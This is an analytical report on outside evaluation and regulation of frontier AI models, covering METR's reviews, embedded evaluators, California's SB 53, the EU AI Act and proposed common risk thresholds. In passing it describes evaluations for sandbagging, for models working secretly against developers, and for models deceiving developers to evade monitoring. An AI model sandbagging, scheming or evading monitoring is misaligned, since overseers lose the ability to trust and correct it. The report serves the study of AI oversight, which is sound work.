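METR was much more financially independent than Gujarat's old auditors, but its freedom to report its findings was less protected. A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication entirely. Anthropic did neither, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

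Anthropic also controlled most of the facts. In an earlier review in 2025, METR had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith, and thought its own methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game them. Access to the full text helps with part of this problem, although even an unredacted report contains only what the company put in it. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the company's redactions were reasonable, which ordinary readers can't do.

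METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents might act against their developers from inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working the models write out before answering. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which confidential evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where noted, no company had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. This statement is more useful to readers than an ordinary redaction, which doesn't show whether the missing passage matters.

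### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release. They do well on two of the six questions because taxpayers fund them and they design their own tests. They can also work with classified information about weapons, which most private evaluators never see. They could therefore add a great deal on nuclear and radiological weapons, for which OpenAI has no thresholds.

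The institutes' access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Their testers have found ways around companies' safeguards, and companies have fixed some flaws before or soon after release. But neither institute can block a release or declare that a model has crossed a company's threshold. If CAISI told OpenAI that a model was too dangerous to sell, OpenAI would have strong political and commercial reasons to listen, but its own Safety Advisory Group and executives would still decide under its framework.

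Government testing has also left gaps. According to a critic who reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation, both institutes tested the model's cybersecurity skills and CAISI tested its knowledge of biology, alongside private evaluators. Another private group, Apollo Research, looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. The critic found no outside evaluator for AI self-improvement, the third danger for which OpenAI has thresholds. METR's June test of the later GPT-5.6 Sol partly filled this gap, but METR had to rely in part on OpenAI's own benchmark scores.

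Governments are also trying to make tests more comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has issued guidance for outside evaluators, which UK AISI expects will make their results easier to compare. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, says it has "re-focused" on the science of measurement. Better methods would help evaluators design tests, but they don't give evaluators the right to see a model or publish their findings.

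### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could avoid several of the problems METR had with the staff survey. They could read the original answers, speak to the five employees directly, and see worrying results that never reached a report.

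Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the company. It may not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
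- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect such things as security, privacy and trade secrets.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

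These conditions cover pay, access, methods and publication. The company can still choose among qualified evaluators, and it still declares the alert level. It could therefore meet all five conditions and reject its evaluators' conclusion, although it would have to do so in public.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator did not meet the condition on other business. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would do the work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. NPR pointed out that Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to large companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December 2025 that the two would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, according to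 *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, whereas the non-profits it was talking to would use their own money.

A finding that hurt sales of Claude would also hurt Accenture's own business. None of this shows that Accenture will be lenient, but the Chinese cities' side contracts with monitoring firms show why the conflict matters, since a side business can influence an evaluator even if nobody mentions it.

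The companies also wanted more control over publication than their leaders' statements suggested. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

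The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator might see the methods that give a company its lead. But the same information may show whether a model is dangerous. A new training technique could be both a valuable secret and the reason a model has started to deceive its testers.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the clearest. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether testers can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they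 are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A restriction on interviews may matter more. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, but staff are sometimes the only people who know that a team ignored a result or rushed a test.

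thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, according to what each evaluation needs. There is also a limit that better access would not remove. OpenAI has said that the first assessments will concentrate on its models' alignment and its safeguards. Those are important subjects, but they are not the same as measuring whether a model has reached High or Critical. For now, the embedded evaluators may tell the public a lot about how well OpenAI controls its models without giving it a second reading against the thresholds.

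Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with such evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, their former colleagues may hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward.

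### Can outsiders do the work, and stay outsiders?

The common objection that outsiders don't know enough is partly true. METR did not investigate Anthropic's assumption about other dangerous fields in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. But its strongest criticisms of the staff survey required no secret knowledge of AI. Anyone who designs questionnaires could have seen that an answer option covering 0 to 50 per cent can't establish a very low risk. Anthropic employs people who could have seen this too, yet the survey still became the main evidence. Embedding several organisations with different skills, as the Forum asks, would cover more of the gaps than looking for one evaluator that can judge everything.

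Another objection is that evaluators lack the capacity to keep up. An evaluator told NPR that companies often give them only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five working days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but was given only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that at least 20 working days are often necessary.

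However, SecureBio lacked time rather than skill, and OpenAI set the timetable. OpenAI itself took more than three weeks to decide how to rate Astra's cybersecurity abilities. A developer that gives evaluators four days can't fairly complain that their results are limited. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, writes that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and make its methods more independent "in appropriate contexts", wording that leaves the developer to decide when the context is appropriate.

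Outside evaluators' lack of security clearance is a barrier in a few areas, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Government institutes can cover some of these areas, either by testing models themselves or by checking the work of private evaluators whose staff have clearance. The lack of clearance doesn't justify keeping outsiders away from a staff survey or an estimate of how fast models are improving.

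The hardest objection to answer seems to be that closer access can make an evaluator less independent. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that this is hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. Some measures that companies have discussed to protect their secrets would make the problem worse. Reuters reported that one idea under consideration was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make the evaluator depend heavily on a single client. Another idea in those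 talks was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for employees to speak candidly.

In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms became much more honest once someone else assigned and paid them and a second team might repeat their measurements. That offers some hope, because some researchers had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. But the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator may spend months among people it comes to like. At Davis-Besse, government inspectors stationed at the plant failed to follow up the signs of corrosion.

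An embedded team should therefore face back-checks too. A second group that has never worked inside the company could re-examine the tests and records behind a random sample of the team's conclusions. That group would need the same confidential material, which it can currently get only if the company agrees.

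## What does the law require of thresholds and of those who measure?

A law could give outside evaluators the access they now get only by agreement, and an EU law partly does. US state laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. None of the laws in the table sets a capability level at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory. The only fixed threshold they set for models is the amount of computing power used in training.

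The table compares three laws with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

| Rule | Who sets the capability threshold? | Who measures? | Who can overrule the developer? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Nobody before release; the Attorney General can sue afterwards | $1 million per violation |
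| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The developer | The developer, normally with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Commission, which can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
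| White House Accord | The company | The company; an outside auditor checks its controls | Nobody outside the company | None |

### California makes the promise enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

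The framework only has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of third parties. The law doesn't require a threshold at any particular level, and a developer can comply without hiring an outside evaluator.

The state defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. But nobody can measure such harm before a model's release, so the developer still decides which test results suggest that it is likely.

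A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk mainly embarrassment, but under SB 53 the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't say how to count violations, so a safeguard missing for eleven months might be one violation or many.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely but unreasonably believed a borderline model was safe could not rely on this exception. The Attorney General could therefore, in principle, act against self-serving judgement without proving that anyone lied. However, competent teams disagree about how to test for these dangers, so a company could often find experts to call its judgement reasonable.

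Requiring developers to follow their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises filters that stop 95 per cent of attempts to get help with weapons on every platform, and another promises "appropriate" filters. If both leave their filters off on the same kind of platform, the Attorney General has a much easier case against the first. Developers can also keep the document they write for the state separate from their own policy. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the Framework promises less, Anthropic could violate its better-known policy without breaking the law.

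A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore move an inconvenient threshold before explaining why, and the law gives no official the power to reject the explanation.

SB 53 was stronger in an earlier version. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that version required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require them. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of models in internal use confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis. Even $10 million is less than two hours' revenue for the company in the earlier example, which has a $47 billion run rate. The Assembly's analysts called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower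 than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

### Secret reports and protected employees

SB 53 gives the state some information that the public lacks. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The requirement covers the period before release, when a company may already be using a powerful model to build the next one. The office must keep the summaries confidential, so outside researchers can't compare them with what the company says publicly.

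If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then find out what the developer knew at the time.

Employees who assess or manage these risks get legal protection if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. It would therefore not clearly cover the two researchers who believed OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with evaluators. Legislators had also removed contractors from the protected group.

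### The first year

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put the law into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. They see this as a way out of a dilemma, since a government that acts early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave people unprotected. A law that produces evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

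After a year in which models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

The statute requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers therefore might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, or a long gap in biological-weapons filters that nobody was known to have exploited.

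"Verify" also overstates what the state can do. SB 53 lets officials receive reports and go to court, but it gives no agency the right to test a model. The law's first year provides little evidence of whether it changes behaviour, because the state's first summary of reported incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. Carnegie's contributors know the field well and are close to the organisations involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the Californian office that receives reports under SB 53.

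Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act imposes largely the same duty on developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, with higher fines for repeated violations.

### What may an auditor test?

Illinois' law, SB 315, provides for independent audits, unlike California's. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor has to assess. California's abandoned audit requirement would have had auditors assess whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol. An auditor could have found that a company skipped a test it had promised or left a filter off. But if the protocol set a very high threshold and the company measured its model below it, the auditor would have had to report full compliance, even if the auditor thought the model was dangerous.

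Two other Californian bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries and damage. This would give developers a strong reason to submit to outside scrutiny, but if they could choose among certifiers, the most lenient might attract the most business, as happened with Gujarat's pollution auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would help people identify bad auditors, but it would not give auditors access to models.

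The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, mostly by capability, and decide which safeguards each tier needs, much as in California. But they must normally also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.

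Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, if the company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission's experts can therefore assess whether the model is dangerous as well as whether the company followed its own procedure. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Of the three laws in the table, only the EU's lets a public body replace the developer's assessment with its own.

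### The one fixed number

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

Developers can estimate the total before they start. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be well over the European threshold and well under the American one.

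An inspector can also check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. They would pass 10²⁵ after about two weeks and 10²⁶ after about 145 days. A large training run also shows up in chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud providers' records, so a company would struggle to hide most of it from someone with access to them. Computing power has an agreed unit and a second way to measure it, which tests for biological weapons lack.

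In most cases, though, the developer supplies this reading too. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. SB 53 does not require companies to report the number of operations, so each company works out for itself whether the law applies. It does require California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify them.

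Training computation is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. If better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.8 a year, as Anthropic estimated, a developer could match a model just over the Californian threshold with about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, and with fewer than 10²⁵ after three years. The model trained after three years would be as dangerous as the first but would fall below both the Californian and European thresholds. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but it doesn't clearly count the computation behind a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one.

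Computing power also doesn't show whether a model is good at biology or at poetry. Once all of a company's models are above 10²⁶, that threshold no longer separates the ordinary ones from the alarming ones, so it would be nearly useless as an alert level.

But the laws don't use the threshold as an alert level. Crossing it obliges a company to write documents and assess risks, and a company included by mistake loses some staff time. An imperfect number that everyone can calculate is a sensible way to decide who has to report. The EU also lets the Commission correct errors in both directions. The Commission can accept a company's argument that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and it can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

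### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

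The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor can therefore report that a company's monitoring is not working, but has no clear mandate to say that the company set an alert threshold too high or that a model has crossed one. The accord also names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

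The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now, it adds a public promise by all six companies, including some that had said less about outside auditing than Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists can at least ask each company who its auditor is.

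### Amodei asks for a regulator

By late November, two companies had reported reaching thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had rated a model called GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under SB 53, what each company then had to do depended on the commitments in its own framework.

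On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would move many of these decisions to the government. It would cover only the leading developers, who would assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or testers they license would carry out what he called "rigorous, mandatory testing" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Regulators could then block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Leading developers would also have to host embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.

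Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set the thresholds and could stop a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Capabilities are more closely related to the danger than computing power, which is easy to check, but the agency would face all the problems of measuring them. He proposed no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say which existing models would exceed them.

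Amodei's most concrete number is the length of a waiting period. A company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The wait would limit how often AI could improve itself. If each generation had to help build the next and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. A 60-day wait would rule out the four-week generations that OpenAI gives as an example of its Critical level, if each new model did much of the work on the next.

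The rule limits the number of steps but not their size. Someone must also decide whether a new model is "much more capable" than the last. If the developer decides, the waiting period also depends on self-measurement, and a company could avoid it by releasing improvements to its researchers in small instalments.

### Too weak, or too much power for the state?

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, called the waiting periods "too fast". In comments reported by Common Dreams (2026), he said that the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement and would not prevent a dramatic acceleration. The arithmetic above partly supports him, because four large steps a year could be much faster than today's progress. His objection is weaker if the agency uses its powers to extend a wait or block a model.

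Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so approving models one at a time could give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on dangerously. Current tests are imprecise, so a regulator's decision would depend heavily on whether it had to prove a model dangerous or the company had to prove it safe. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid such judgements for the most powerful systems by permanently banning "superintelligent" AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Someone would still have to decide which models were superintelligent.

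Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for its proposals. The only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm, which a regulator could seldom show in advance. Amodei argues nearly the opposite in the essay, saying that states should be free to go further than federal law and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

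Others think the proposals give the state too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that established companies would write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The exemption for smaller companies answers part of this, but a start-up would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. His worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because an agency with no published threshold could favour one company or yield to political pressure, and outsiders would struggle to prove it, as they did with the colour-coded terrorism alerts.

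*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay from Hyperdimensional, accepts that the public relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" but doubts that policymakers could yet design good standards for the labs. That doubt is a reason to begin with rules that produce information, as California did. It is a weaker reason to leave the measuring to the companies, since an agency could test models and publish its findings for a few years before it gained the power to block any models.

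Rivals abroad might not wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so one 90-day wait could equal a quarter to a half of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. He would also tighten export controls on advanced chips and limit China's remote use of data centres, to slow Chinese developers while American ones wait.

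## Could one published scale govern every developer's deployments?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of hacking ability, but only GPT-5.5 crossed a threshold set by its developer. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

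*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses these two releases to argue for a common floor, meaning minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring models against them that would apply to every developer. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. Such a floor looks workable for cyberattacks, but the evidence is too thin to set one for biological weapons. The proposed floor for automated research is so high that a company could cross its own threshold and remain far below it. Any common scale would also need someone other than the developers to measure the models and keep the rules in force.

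### Putting a price on cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

E = N × P × h

where E is the expected harm in a year, N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over every kind of attack. A multiplier then allows for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers (a public API) counts as 1. Weights that anyone can download count as 2, because users can copy the model freely and strip out its safeguards.

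In one calculation, the researchers assume that there would be 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks on large companies a year without AI, and that a model like Mythos Preview would add another 5,000. They set the chance of success at 0.6, based on the model's six completions in ten, and the harm from each successful attack at $4 million. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Ten calculations of this kind, ranging from phishing to attacks on national infrastructure, add up to $67.9 billion.

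| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers are ranges because they depend on the attacker. A government can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can.

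The researchers estimated almost every input themselves, as they acknowledge. They chose the attack figures to match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, which has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They cite no source for the release multipliers. They also leave out what defenders gain from AI, although most of the total comes from phishing and similar crimes, where they think AI defences are most mature. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 0.084 instead of 0.6, which would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

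Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that publicly releasing such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, but the law applies it to a single incident, and their total comes mostly from small crimes.

Even this conclusion doesn't help much in judging a particular model. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because phishing needs so little skill. Weak models would exceed a $1 billion threshold along with strong ones.

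The proposed floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the simulated attack even once, within a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs, both fixed in advance. The budget matters because models succeed more often when they can write more text. No model had completed the attack before 2026. Higher steps would cover finding unknown software flaws without help and breaking into well-defended systems.

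The proposed rule lets one lucky run decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the specified type of interval (Clopper–Pearson), a single success is always enough. The rule can also miss a real capability, which is more worrying. A model that can complete the attack one time in ten would fail all ten runs 35 per cent of the time. With 30 runs, it would fail them all only 4 per cent of the time.

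### Why there is no number for biology

The same formula doesn't work for biological weapons because researchers can't check any of its terms. They can use records of breaches and losses to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P, and h is hypothetical.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Existing tests mostly measure planning and design, where models already do very well, and provide much less evidence about the physical work. Suppose the physical stages together have a one in a thousand chance of success. If AI raised the chance of good planning from 50 to 100 per cent, the overall chance would double from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, but the attack would still almost certainly fail. The physical stages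 may become less of an obstacle, since AI tools are starting to help with laboratory work, and an attacker who can't use one method may find another.

Anthropic's series of trials with experts comes closest to testing the whole process. Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Outsiders also can't repeat the trials.

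A common threshold needs a test that is hard enough for current models, has been validated by several companies, and covers every stage of a biological attack. Anterola and colleagues found no such test. They can only describe a possible floor, which would require biosecurity experts to estimate how much AI helps at each stage. Simulations would combine these estimates, and the floor would apply if, for example, AI at least doubled the chance of success in a tenth of the simulated cases. The help would also have to come at the physical stages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already describe their lower biological thresholds in similar words, but those descriptions don't specify anything an inspector could measure.

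### Detecting a jump in the pace of AI

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues set aside harm and measure how quickly a company's models improve:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier and a later model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The index combines many benchmarks and can add new ones as the old ones become too easy. A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its earlier trend over at least three months. The trend comes from a fixed past period because r might never reach five times a baseline that kept rising with progress.

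Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026, about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of about 2.7, well short of five.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. By one measure, it is equivalent to the doubling in Anthropic's. Doubling the rate of progress for a year produces one extra year of progress. A fivefold rate produces four extra years of progress per year, so it produces one extra year in three months. The researchers chose OpenAI's version because a model must be more capable to meet it, which should make it acceptable to every company as a minimum.

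A rule that every company can accept is likely to be the weakest available. To cross the common threshold, Anthropic would have to gain more than 20 points in three months, more than it gained in the almost one year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic would not have crossed the common threshold, although the company has since declared that it has met its own.

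A company can also lower its measured rate of progress by delaying a release. If it gained 21 points in three months and then held the model back for another three, the public dates would show a rate of 42 points a year, about 2.6 times the trend, instead of 84. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest outside audits that could establish when a model was ready. The test also doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes, such as a larger supply of chips. The researchers reply that a sudden acceleration may call for extra caution whatever caused it.

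### A two-month limit and a government hazard scale

The critic who found no outside evaluator for self-improvement in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation has proposed a simpler rule. OpenAI would halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passed two months, and an independent body would decide when that had happened. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The critic concedes that this figure is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but wants a concrete commitment to replace OpenAI's undefined "several months".

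A two-month limit needs to specify whether it counts working time or calendar time. Two months of 40-hour weeks is about 350 hours of work. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the proposal assumes, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach that limit in about 16 months. If two months means 1,460 hours of calendar time, it would take about 23 months. METR counts working time, so developers would probably have less than the two years the critic hopes for.

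Two months is also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR said in May that its measurements were unreliable. If a developer allowed for the same error as in the earlier 16-hour example, it would have to act when the measured horizon reached about 80 hours. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of 80 hours.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The document is a political proposal without legal force, and it isn't clear who wrote it. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety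 levels for laboratories. Examiners would work inside the AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

The proposal specifies who should decide but gives no values for the levels. The agencies would have six months to publish them, which seems optimistic given how little evidence there is on biology.

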